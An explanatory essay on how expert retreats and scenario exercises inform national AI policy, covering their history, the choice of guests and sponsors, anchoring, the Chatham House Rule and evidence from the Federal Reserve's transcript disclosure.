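# Expert retreats and scenario planning for national AI policy: how they are run and what they can show

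## What an expert retreat on AI policy is, and where the method came from

An expert retreat on AI policy is a closed meeting, held away from ordinary business for one to several days, in which invited specialists and decision-makers work through how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and what a government should do about it. The convener, typically a research institute, foundation or government department, sets the agenda, chooses the guests and usually writes any public report. Conveners often apply the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who attended.

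One such retreat took place on 7–9 May 2026 at Sunnylands, an estate in Rancho Mirage, California, that hosts policy meetings. Sunnylands partnered with RAND, a research institute with a long record in national security. According to Sunnylands (2026), the guests were senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties, researchers, and leaders from several of the most advanced AI laboratories. They discussed how the United States could keep its lead in AI and how AI is affecting cybersecurity. They also responded in real time to a simulated crisis in a "cyber surprise" exercise.

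Sunnylands published two paragraphs about these three days, with no names, description of the simulated crisis or recommendations. The closest they come to a finding is that the exercise brought out a shared worry about how fast capabilities are advancing and whether existing systems can keep pace. An outsider cannot tell whether the exercise produced that worry or the guests arrived with it. Organizers of a closed meeting can publish more than this. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), the report of another AI gathering, describes the substance of its sessions. For example, participants in a workshop on AI-powered fraud agreed that the country urgently needs new ways to verify identity and more data sharing between sectors.

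### Scenarios, forecasts and the four jobs of a retreat

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, meant for planning rather than prediction. A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, so that someone can score it later. People often mix up the two, which causes much of the confusion about what retreats achieve.

In one invented scenario, a criminal group in 2028 rents AI agents to look for flaws in the software that controls a national electricity grid. The agents find flaws faster than the operator can fix them. The government learns of the problem from journalists, and ministers have one day to choose between disconnecting two regions and asking a foreign AI company for help.

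An invented forecast on the same subject might read, "By 31 December 2028 the national cybersecurity agency will publicly attribute a power cut affecting at least 100,000 customers to an attack in which AI agents found the flaw. Probability: 8%." On 1 January 2029 anyone can check whether that happened. Checking a few dozen such forecasts gives much better evidence of the forecaster's accuracy than checking one.

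Nobody can score the grid story that way, but it is useful to ask whether its events are consistent with each other and whether the government's current plan would still work if they happened. The story is also much less likely than it feels. Suppose it needs five steps, each with a 70% chance given the steps before it. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, and each further detail that makes the story more vivid lowers that chance.

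Futures researchers use the word "scenario" more broadly. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) repeat a common division of scenarios into those about what will happen, those about what can happen, and those about how to reach a chosen target. Retreats on AI mostly use the second kind, which is what "scenario" means here.

Facilitation means running the discussion. The facilitator sets the tasks, keeps time and stops the most senior guest from dominating, without taking sides. Elicitation is narrower. It is a set procedure for getting judgements from experts, often as numbers, and even a very well facilitated retreat may not include it.

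A convener may ask a retreat to do any of four jobs:

- Surface risks and opportunities that the government has not thought of.
- Estimate how likely particular developments are, and by when. This is the job that needs elicitation.
- Test policies, by asking how a plan would hold up if a given scenario came true. One way is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants play officials facing an unfolding fictional crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three of these, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials in the role of cabinet members.
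- Build relationships among people who may have to work together in a real crisis. RAND and Sunnylands held an earlier AI retreat on 12–14 December 2024, between a presidential election and the inauguration. Sunnylands' *Disruptive Geopolitical Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts a network of industry and government leaders among its results, and the fuller text on the Sunnylands site adds an exchange of information between the outgoing and incoming administrations.

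Success at one of these jobs is not evidence of success at another. Participants can build good relationships and still agree on probabilities that are badly wrong. The jobs also compete for time and need different conditions. A loose agenda and openness to odd ideas help a group identify risks, but people estimate likelihoods better when they commit to a number before hearing what prominent participants think.

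The second job, assigning probabilities, is historically unusual and is missing from two published lists of what political games and scenarios are for. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959), which assessed the political games RAND ran in the 1950s, lists three benefits: educating the players, testing a strategy before it is used in real events, and finding problems for research. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios between 2015 and early 2025 and found five main aims, including anticipating threats and gathering what the people affected need and value.

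### From RAND to Shell to Mont Fleur

The scenario half of the method comes from military planning. Herman Kahn and colleagues at RAND began using scenarios in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) describes how Kahn used them to lay out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events led to different outcomes, some preferable to others.

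Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Two of the uses Kahn listed still explain most of the appeal of scenarios. They force analysts to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and they serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce. There were very few real cases of nuclear war, and the same is true of most of what worries governments about advanced AI.

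Kahn also answered the charge that scenarios may be so far from reality that they mislead. He replied that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that if one is unrealistic, critics should blame that scenario and not the method. This is partly fair, but if every failure counts only against a single scenario, it is hard to see what could count against the method. Kahn was more candid about another weakness, conceding that scenarios may help little or not at all with the possibilities they leave out.

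The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took the technique into business. *Ghost in a Shell*, a history drawn from the company's scenario archives, records that the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part in a 1967 exercise on the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) candidly describes early attempts that failed. A trial in France combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, to produce four scenarios. They were tidy but did not help anyone make decisions. Shell's first set of global scenarios, in the early 1970s, did not help its top managers make decisions either.

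For the next set of scenarios, Wack's team studied the oil-producing countries one by one and concluded that none had both large reserves and a large need to spend the money. Those with the oil would therefore eventually prefer to leave it in the ground. In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, supply was disrupted and prices rose steeply. In the second, supply proved sufficient, and the planners used it to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One scenario in the second family, called "three-miracles", required huge oil finds in every region at once (Shell's own exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance), producer countries willing to run down their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to check their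 current strategies against two scenarios from the first family, an early example of using scenarios to test policy.

The scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, about two years after it actually came, in the autumn of 1973. Although the planners had the direction right, Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on what they had learned from the scenarios.

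Management writers later presented this as a case of foresight being rewarded, which *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) disputes. Drawing on archives, it suggests that Shell used scenarios in large part to persuade. Shell wanted to counter the claim, made by the oil producers' cartel OPEC and in the environmental debate, that oil was a limited resource. It also wanted to convince managers, governments and the public that large oil companies had a lasting role. The two accounts are compatible on at least one point, since Wack also describes presentations in which Shell warned the governments of oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption. The convener of a scenario exercise can sincerely believe a scenario and also benefit when others believe it.

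At Shell, a planning department wrote the scenarios and then presented them to managers. The other half of the method is the retreat, in which the people who matter build the scenarios themselves. Its best-known early example is from South Africa. In mid-1991, after Nelson Mandela's release and before the first elections open to all races, the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the country's economic future. He instead assembled 22 politicians, activists, trade unionists, academics and business people, and brought in Adam Kahane of Shell as facilitator. They met at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town for three workshops of three days each, in September 1991, November 1991 and March 1992.

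Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) sets out the procedure. The team first agreed on a description of the country's crisis, then brainstormed 30 stories about the next ten years. It sifted these for plausibility and internal consistency, which left nine, and cut the nine to four by the end of the second workshop. Participants could object that a story would not happen, but not that they disliked it. A story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa fell on those grounds. The survivors were:

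- Ostrich: no negotiated settlement, and the government remains unrepresentative.
- Lame Duck: a settlement, but a slow and indecisive transition under a weak coalition.
- Icarus: a fast transition, after which the new government spends more than the economy can bear.
- Flight of the Flamingos: sustainable policies, with inclusive growth and democracy.

The team published the four scenarios as a newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented them to more than fifty groups, including the leaders of the main liberation movements. The names caught on, and F. W. de Klerk, leader of the governing National Party, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich." The Icarus scenario probably mattered most, because several of the left's most influential economists had publicly endorsed a warning against policies that much of the left wanted.

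In his introduction to the report, Kahane credits Mont Fleur with a shared vocabulary, new contacts across party lines and at least one party rethinking its approach to the constitutional talks. But Kahane was the facilitator, and dozens of other forums were running in South Africa in the same years. He gives them part of the credit, and nobody can separate out the three workshops' share. He also acknowledges as a failure the absence of the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter. Mont Fleur's claim to success is strongest on the fourth job, relationships. It never attempted the second, as the team attached no probabilities to its stories.

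### The first AI retreats

AI researchers adopted the format later and used it differently. In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, gathered a panel of researchers at Asilomar, the conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists had agreed limits on recombinant DNA work in 1975. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, had commissioned the study. The panel examined long-term risks and control, nearer-term disruption, and ethics and law. Most members doubted that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, was a serious prospect, but they wanted more research on keeping complex systems safe.

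The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the next two. Its Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 brought academics together with people from the leading companies and led to an open letter on research priorities. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research soon afterwards. The institute's second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, produced 23 principles for the development of AI. A principle went on the list only if at least 90% of the attendees who responded supported it.

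None of the three was a scenario exercise like Mont Fleur, and none had a government as its client. They built a network and a set of shared positions, mostly among people who already worked on AI. The 90% threshold measured agreement among attendees the organisers had chosen, so meeting it was not evidence that the principles were right.

### What conveners do now

Current retreats vary widely in how much they try to do. The Tech Futures Lab's first retreat, on 23–24 June 2026, is at the exploratory end. The founders of the lab, which is part of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, justify meeting by pointing to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, cheap model. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day, but computer scientists at Stanford had seen China's progress coming for months, as Stanford (2026) reports. "Surprises are not surprises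 to everybody," said Amy Zegart, who co-launched the lab. If so, people whom officials never meet often already have the knowledge a government needs. That seems to me the best argument for retreats, though it is much easier to identify the people who foresaw an event after it has happened.

The retreat was meant to explore trajectories that were plausible but not necessarily probable, rather than "to make specific forecasts" (Hoover Institution, 2026). Participants wrote "what if" questions, such as what would happen if non-state groups had large numbers of unmanned weapons, or if AI reduced polarisation among democracies. They also argued for and against common assumptions. One participant questioned whether "race" is the right word for competition between the United States and China, because it has no finish line and other countries may enter.

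The agenda that the Hoover Institution published does not entirely fit the disclaimer. One 90-minute session was about which technological advances of the next ten years were probable, which were possible and which were long shots. These are judgements of likelihood, but without the numbers or definitions needed to check them in 2036. The session for developing scenarios also lasted 90 minutes, whereas the Mont Fleur team had nine days spread over half a year. A group can produce prompts for later work in 90 minutes, which is roughly what the lab wanted. On the second afternoon, participants were scheduled to vote on topics for future research and exercises before a last working session on the lab's year ahead.

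Salzburg Global, a non-profit that convenes leaders from many countries, runs a yearly retreat for senior public servants in which AI is one subject among many. *Strategy and Implementation in a Permanent Polycrisis* (Alton, 2024) reports on the meeting of 8–10 May 2024 at Hartwell House in England. It lists 26 participants besides the organisers, 14 of them government officials, from countries including Singapore, Estonia, South Africa and Japan. They compared how their governments plan, and British officials demonstrated tools, including a grid for sorting the forces behind change by importance and certainty. *Responding to a New Era* (Salzburg Global, 2026) describes plans for the 2026 retreat, two residential days at a château in France with "scenario lenses", debates and small-group work under the Chatham House Rule.

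Salzburg Global openly puts relationships first in these retreats, listing trust-building among the goals of the network behind them. This leaves less room for depth on any one technology. In 2024 the participants drew up principles for six emerging technologies, from quantum computing to artificial wombs. The two for AI were to keep clear lines of accountability for what AI systems produce and to shift incentives towards AI for the public good.

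## Choosing the question, the sponsor and the participants

Much of what a retreat can show depends on choices the convener makes before anyone arrives, including the question, the period the scenarios cover, the participants, the sponsors and the background reading.

### The decision and its owner

A three-day meeting needs a question narrower than "What should Australia do about AI?", preferably one that names a decision somebody is about to take. For example, should Australia's AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI systems, cover every high-risk sector or only threats to national security?

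The convener then has to find out who will make that decision, and it may not be the most senior guest. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources leaves existing agencies and regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields. An Australian retreat on "AI risk" therefore has many possible clients and may not be useful to any of them.

The Minderoo Foundation, a large Australian philanthropy, convened a roundtable at Parliament House in Canberra on 14 May 2026. Its *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* names three ministers who attended, with responsibility for defence, industry and technology. But the first two of the report's seven priorities are a legal duty of care for online platforms and reform of the Privacy Act, which are the responsibility of the communications minister and the attorney-general. The report doesn't name either of them as a guest.

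The scenarios' time horizon should extend at least until the decision takes effect, and preferably until the government could easily reverse it. Power for data centres takes years to build. The mining company Fortescue (2026) expects to finish a 200-megawatt renewable energy project by 2028, after its board approved it in April 2026. Access to AI models can change overnight. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) describes a US directive of June 2026 that suspended access to two Anthropic models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone, including Americans. A retreat on data centres therefore needs scenarios that reach well into the 2030s, while one on access to models could usefully cover only the next eighteen months.

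The convener must also decide whether the scenarios include the government's own future actions. The June directive belongs in a scenario at an Australian retreat, because Australia does not control it, but at an American retreat it is one of the options the participants are testing.

If the purpose is to test policies, the scenarios should usually leave out the government's own moves, so that participants can try each policy against each scenario. Shell worked this way when it asked its companies to check their strategies against scenarios about oil supply. If a scenario already includes a successful AI law in 2027, the organizers cannot count the law's success as a finding, because they assumed it. The Mont Fleur team, by contrast, wanted to influence what South Africa's leaders chose to do, so its four stories differed mainly in those choices.

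Leaving the government out of the scenarios works less well for a powerful country. Few people would believe a scenario in which the US government does nothing about AI for five years. An American convener could instead write current policy into every scenario as a stated baseline and vary only the options being tested.

### How the invitation list limits the result

A group cannot discuss a risk that none of its members has noticed. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant experts have noticed a risk, and the convener picks n experts independently and at random. Each expert has missed the risk with probability 1 − p, so all n have missed it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one has noticed it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

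If 10% of experts see a risk, the chance that at least one of 30 guests sees it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% see it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, and the convener would need 149 guests to raise it to 95%. So 30 guests are enough to pick up a worry that a tenth of the field shares, but the government has probably heard it already.

Guests at a real retreat are not chosen independently, because conveners invite people they know, who recommend colleagues who have read the same papers. One way to model this is to suppose that the 30 guests form ten groups of three, and that everyone in a group sees the same risks. The convener then has ten chances, rather than 30, to include someone who sees a particular risk. Another way is to suppose that nobody in half of all professional networks has heard of the risk, while experts in the other half are twice as likely as the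 average expert to see it. A convener who takes all 30 guests from one network, without knowing which kind it is, then has a 50% chance of inviting nobody who could raise the risk.

| Guest list | Chance that someone sees a risk known to 10% of experts | Same, for a risk known to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 independent guests | 96% | 45% |
| 60 independent guests | 99.8% | 70% |
| 30 guests in ten like-minded trios | 65% | 18% |
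| 30 guests from one network | 50% | 35% |

Inviting more people from the same network cannot raise the figure in the last row above 50%, but giving six of the 30 seats to experts picked at random from the whole field raises it to about 73%. All these figures are upper limits, because a participant who sees a risk may not mention it.

Published guest lists suggest that different retreats invite some of the same people. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists the people who attended the first meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures on 13 July 2023 (OECD, 2023). Fathom, a non-profit that promotes its own model of AI governance, names eight guests from its first Ashby Workshops, held in Virginia in January 2025. Three of the eight are also on the OECD list: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jason Matheny of RAND. Famous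 guests probably overlap more than the rest, so the share among all 180 people at Ashby is likely lower than three in eight. There were good reasons to invite each of the three, but a government that hears the same opinion at two retreats may have heard it from the same person.

### Three conveners and their interests

A sponsor can have considerable influence on a retreat by choosing the topic and guests, even without dictating the conclusions. The sponsors in three recent cases had quite different kinds of interest.

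The first is a one-day dialogue that the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, held in Sydney for 60 experts on 7 May 2025. Microsoft and the Australian industry department supported the event, according to the centre's *Aligning security and economic interests in the age of AI*. The speakers included a regional vice president for external and legal affairs from Microsoft and the department's most senior official. The centre's *Sources of funding* page lists Microsoft, the Australian government and the US State Department among its regular funders. The centre says on the same page that it has sole editorial control and does not advocate on behalf of third parties.

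The Sydney record warns that blunt regulation is likely to have unintended consequences, and that flawed evidence about public trust could lead to unnecessary regulation. Microsoft would presumably agree. But the record also reports the contrary view, that existing laws may not cover all the harms, so it is not one-sided.

The centre describes itself as a think tank for the Australian–US relationship, and its published policy work fits that description. In the report the centre published in August 2026, Merchant urges Australia to accept that it depends on the United States for the most advanced AI and to bargain for good terms. Merchant recommends that Australia sign formal agreements with American laboratories and host the data centres that train their models. The centre attributes such views to their authors alone.

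Minderoo, which convened the Canberra roundtable, campaigns openly for regulation. Three months before the event, Calabrese (2026) called on the foundation's behalf for "clear, enforceable rules" in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*. The outcomes report names 26 attendees, six of whom were ministers, officials or political staff. Six of the other 20 had ties to Minderoo. Four worked for it, including Calabrese. Two, including the facilitator, were co-directors of a university institute that Minderoo helps fund, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*. However, participants were able to add the use of creative work to train AI, which was not on the agenda, and it became the fourth priority.

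Minderoo also has a financial interest. Minderoo Foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025* values its Fortescue shares at A$3.7 billion, out of a total fund of A$7.0 billion. Minderoo co-founder Andrew Forrest is Fortescue's executive chairman. Twenty days before the roundtable, Fortescue announced the renewable project mentioned above, a US$680 million investment aimed partly at data centres. The roundtable's fifth priority was a data centre strategy "anchored in energy". Nothing indicates that the shares shaped this advice, and many people who own none think that Australia's land and sunshine suit data centres. But the outcomes report does not disclose the holding.

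The two Australian conveners have published conflicting advice on the AI Safety Institute. Minderoo's Canberra participants wanted it to have more resources and enforcement capability, and wanted Australia to test models for use in healthcare, finance and energy. Merchant wants the institute to do only national security evaluations. The disagreement comes largely from their different starting questions, which a minister who heard only one side might not notice. Minderoo asked how to build public trust, which favours visible protection across everyday life. Merchant asked what would give Australia leverage in Washington, and argues that a broad institute would duplicate work the Americans can get elsewhere.

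Fathom states in *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026) that it takes no money from corporations, including AI laboratories, but it does have an interest in a policy. It promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards, and it credits the 2025 Ashby Workshops with helping to launch the idea. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report* (2025) includes third-party evaluation among the ideas that won broad support there. Three months after the workshops, Fathom published an open letter supporting SB 813, a California bill based on Fathom's model. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) names Bengio, an Ashby guest, among the signatories.

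An early version of the bill would have shielded developers of certified AI from some injury and damage claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version described Fathom, the bill's sponsor, as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the certifiers. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the legislature passed a later version on 30 August 2026, and Fathom says Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five certifiers. Ashby seems to work as a way of moving an idea into law, but that does not show that the idea is good. When the leading advocate of a policy picks the guests and writes the report, "broad support" is weak evidence for the policy.

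### Whether to invite AI companies

The main reason to invite AI companies is that they know about capabilities the public has not seen. Merchant cites Anthropic, which withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and at first gave access only to the US government and a handful of mostly American firms. He also cites OpenAI, which limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users. Officials who have not used such systems are planning for older technology, and the Sydney record also stresses the gap between what companies and governments know. No developer of leading AI models was among the named guests in Canberra, so that roundtable had no first-hand source on unreleased systems.

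Caution is needed because the companies have a stake in the advice. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026), AI companies are spending heavily in Washington to influence policy, and Anthropic planned to triple its policy team and open a permanent office there. A company can favour rules that it sincerely thinks are wise and that also burden its rivals more. Outsiders will struggle to tell these motives apart, particularly when the supporting evidence is secret.

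Whom the company sends matters a great deal. At the OECD meeting, DeepMind's representative was its head of global policy and public affairs, while Microsoft's was its chief scientific officer. A head of public affairs may know little about unreleased models and has a professional duty to advance the company's position. A sensible compromise is to ask for technical staff, use them as witnesses in the session on capabilities, and have people without a commercial stake draft the recommendations. The drafters would then lack the companies' knowledge of what is practical to implement, but the companies can comment on a draft in writing.

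### Pre-reads and safeguards

Most conveners send guests a background paper, or pre-read. It saves time and gives people from different fields a common vocabulary, but it can also anchor them, pulling their later judgements towards the first figure or framing they meet. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in 1974. Volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A date for human-level AI in a well-written paper from the host probably has a stronger effect than a meaningless number.

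Choosing which true fact to put first can have a similar effect. When Minderoo polled 2,010 Australians in January 2026, the most popular option was a balanced approach that protects people while allowing innovation. When the choice was only between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict. A pre-read that led with the first result could start a different conversation from one that led with the second. Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* presents the roundtable as the next step in "putting that evidence in front of the leaders", and the first theme in the outcomes report is public trust through safeguards. The guests may well have held this view already, but nobody recorded their views before they saw the polling, so there is no way to check.

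The simplest safeguard is therefore to collect each guest's written judgements before sending anything out. Another is to commission two rival papers of equal length and have half the guests start with one and half with the other. For the mandate of the AI Safety Institute, organisers could use two existing reports, Merchant's and the Canberra outcomes report. This approach has some experimental support. In 2000 the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found that a suggested price swayed even car experts valuing a used car, and that the effect shrank when the experts had to think of reasons the price might be wrong.

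Before sending invitations, conveners can also publish their selection criteria, such as a limit on guests from any one employer and a minimum number from outside the field. Outsiders can then judge whether the conveners followed their own plan, which they cannot do from a list of names alone. The OECD offers a partial example. It published names and affiliations, reported that its 54 experts came from at least 21 countries and that about a third were women, and committed to improving that share.

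Finally, the convener can invite several people who disagree with it, so that nobody has to object alone. The OECD group included critics of the industry from the AI Now Institute and Access Now alongside staff from OpenAI and Meta. Its members agreed not to force a consensus, and the OECD's summary records their disagreements, such as whether to release powerful models openly. Fathom could easily find dissenters on independent verification. The Senate committee's analysis names two opponents of SB 813 that are rarely on the same side, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

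## The Chatham House Rule: what it allows and whether it makes people candid

Guests need to know before they speak what others in the room may repeat. The Ashby Workshops, Salzburg Global's retreats and the OECD's expert group on AI futures have all used the Chatham House Rule to settle this. The rule is named after the London home of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, the research institute that devised it in 1927.

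Chatham House's current text of the Rule is one sentence long and can apply to all or part of a meeting. Participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant.

The institute revised the wording in 1992 and 2002. The version in Chatham House (2001), given shortly before the second revision, also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard something at one of the institute's meetings. The current rule omits that clause, so an official can write "I heard this at the Ashby Workshops" in a memo. The older wording, applied to a retreat, would have prohibited this.

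Chatham House uses the Rule at only a small proportion of its own meetings, according to its *Code of conduct*. The code warns organisers not to assume that everyone understands the Rule. It advises them to read it out or send it in advance, make clear whether it covers all or part of the meeting, and record the agreement in writing.

The Rule protects the speaker's identity but, contrary to a common misunderstanding, does not keep the information secret. Suppose an engineer tells a retreat that her company's unreleased model found a serious flaw in hospital software within an hour. An official or a rival company's employee in the room may act on this, and may even publish the claim without its source. The Rule therefore gives companies little reason to share commercial secrets, and a convener who wants to hear them also needs a non-disclosure agreement. If competitors are going to discuss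 their plans, the convener may also need advice on competition law, which the Rule does not override.

### Guest lists, telling details and AI notetakers

Read strictly, the Rule forbids publishing a guest list, because a list reveals who took part. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), an FAQ handout, says the list should not be shared beyond the participants.

Many conveners are less strict. St George's House (2021), which holds policy consultations at Windsor Castle, applies the Rule to comments but usually publishes a list of participants with its report. Salzburg Global did the same for its 2024 retreat, giving names and job titles.

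The OECD's practice is somewhere in between. According to its summary of the expert group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, the Rule applied. The OECD nevertheless names the chairs and the staff who gave presentations and reports what each of them said, leaving only comments from the floor unattributed. It also includes a figure showing who attended and a link to the full membership of more than 65 experts. This would breach the Rule's literal wording unless those named had agreed to it. The policy is quite sensible, since people who chair a public body's meeting have little claim to anonymity, and outsiders need the names to judge whom the convener invited.

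A published list makes unattributed remarks easier to trace. Suppose a retreat lists 30 guests, five of whom work for different companies, and the report says that "a company participant" admitted that their firm's safety tests had missed a dangerous capability. A reader can narrow the speaker down to five people, then to two if only two of the companies build their own models, and to one if only one of those two has announced that it runs such tests. The rapporteur, who writes up the discussion, would then have broken the Rule without naming anyone.

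A rapporteur can guard against this by counting how many people on the list could plausibly have made each remark, and removing details until the count is at least, for example, five. Statisticians use a similar test, called k-anonymity, before they release data about individuals. Some remarks in real reports would fail this test. The OECD summary, for example, quotes one participant word for word on why technology that interferes with human thought deserves serious attention. Anyone with the membership list could look for the experts who work on neurotechnology.

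In the 2026 Ashby report, Fathom says that the workshops were held under the Rule and that everyone quoted gave explicit consent. The report also mentions a panel of national security experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and cites Anthropic as saying that its AI model Claude now does all of the company's coding. That statement reveals an affiliation but isn't a quotation, so Fathom's assurance doesn't clearly cover it. Anthropic may well have agreed. A convener can avoid the doubt by asking for consent to every attributed statement, quoted or paraphrased.

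AI notetakers create a risk that nobody could have foreseen when the Rule was written. These tools record a meeting and produce a transcript, often with a name beside each remark. Sharing the transcript with other participants does not break the Rule, but the software company is not a participant, and it may keep a copy. *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), a note by the international law firm Clifford Chance, describes a US case in which a court treated the notetaking company Otter.ai as a third-party eavesdropper because it collected and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. In another case, a Fireflies.ai tool kept recording after an employee had left the call in which she was dismissed, then sent her a transcript of what her colleagues said next. She is suing her former employer for discrimination.

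Conveners differ on AI notetaking. ASAE, a US body for people who run associations, bans it in its meetings unless it has given prior approval. Resources for the Future, a US institute that studies environmental policy, allows it with conditions. Its *Chatham House Rule* says that neither human nor AI notes record who spoke or who they work for, and that only participants can ask to see the notes.

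For an AI retreat, the cautious approach is better. Others would like to have the guests' remarks, and some guests will bring their own recording tools out of habit. Clifford Chance also warns of recorders built into tie clips and smart glasses. Removing names from a transcript may not be enough to keep the guests anonymous, since a capable AI model could compare the wording with what they have published and guess who said what. A single human notetaker who writes down points instead of full sentences leaves much less wording to compare.

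### The alternatives

Anyone may publish an "on the record" remark with the speaker's name. Classified discussions are open only to people who have security clearance and need the information, and anyone who leaks them may face prosecution. Officials can't discuss classified material at a retreat just because the Rule applies, since an informal promise doesn't replace clearance.

"Off the record" is much less clear. Chatham House's code defines it as a ban on publishing the information at all. At Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts diplomatic meetings, it means that nobody may quote or identify a participant without that person's permission. Wilton Park's *Event format* adds that all participants receive a report summarising the main conclusions. Salzburg Global's 2024 report describes the same retreat as both off the record and under the Chatham House Rule, but by Chatham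 House's definitions a conversation cannot be both. A guest who knows only one meaning of the term could unknowingly break the rules of an event that uses another.

Opt-in attribution keeps the Rule as the default but lets speakers put their names to particular remarks. The Ashby organisers did this for quotations in 2026, and Alton says all attribution in the 2024 Salzburg report was approved.

| Terms | May participants use what they heard? | May they name the speaker? | Likely penalty for a breach |
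|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes | None, as there is little to breach |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No, nor any other guest | Lost trust and invitations |
| Opt-in attribution | Yes | Only with consent | Lost trust and invitations |
| Off the record (Chatham House's definition) | Not in publications | No | Lost trust and invitations |
| Classified | Only with cleared people who need it | Only among those people | Dismissal or prosecution |

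Opt-in attribution looks like the best default for most AI retreats. But people will tend to put their names to their safest remarks, so the attributed parts of the report may make the discussion look better than it was.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve lost its secrecy

The argument for this secrecy is that people say more useful things when nobody can quote them. Nobody seems to have tested the Rule directly by running similar retreats with and without it. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States.

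Staff had taped the meetings of the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of their past discussions were in an archive. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what the same members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication.

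Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress he feared that if members had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether publication made members less willing to disagree. They looked at disagreement voiced in discussion, which was much more common than formal votes against the chairman. Their data cover 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997, according to *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026). Members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals less often after the change. Meade and Stasavage (2004), a working paper with the same title, had reported an effect on views about both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

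A simple before-and-after comparison could confuse the effect of the change with the effects of shifts in the economy and the debates about it. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to avoid this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to count words, questions and numbers and to sort the discussion by topic, covering the four years before the change and the four years after it. Their main sample was the 19 members who were serving when the news broke.

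They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members report on the economy, mostly from prepared material. In the second, they react to the chairman's proposal on interest rates, with more room to improvise. After the change, members moved from conversation towards speeches in the second part. The average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the Federal Reserve began to edit transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions.

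The stronger test compares newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from how outsiders judge them, so publication should affect them more, while changes in the economy affect everyone at once. Hansen and colleagues estimated how the change affected a member compared with a colleague who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system:

- In the prepared discussion, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48% relative to veterans', and the share of time they spent on data by 24%. They also covered a wider range of topics.
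- In the policy discussion, their statements fell by 34% relative to veterans' and their questions by 52%. They kept to fewer topics, and their estimated probability of not dissenting rose by 3.5%.

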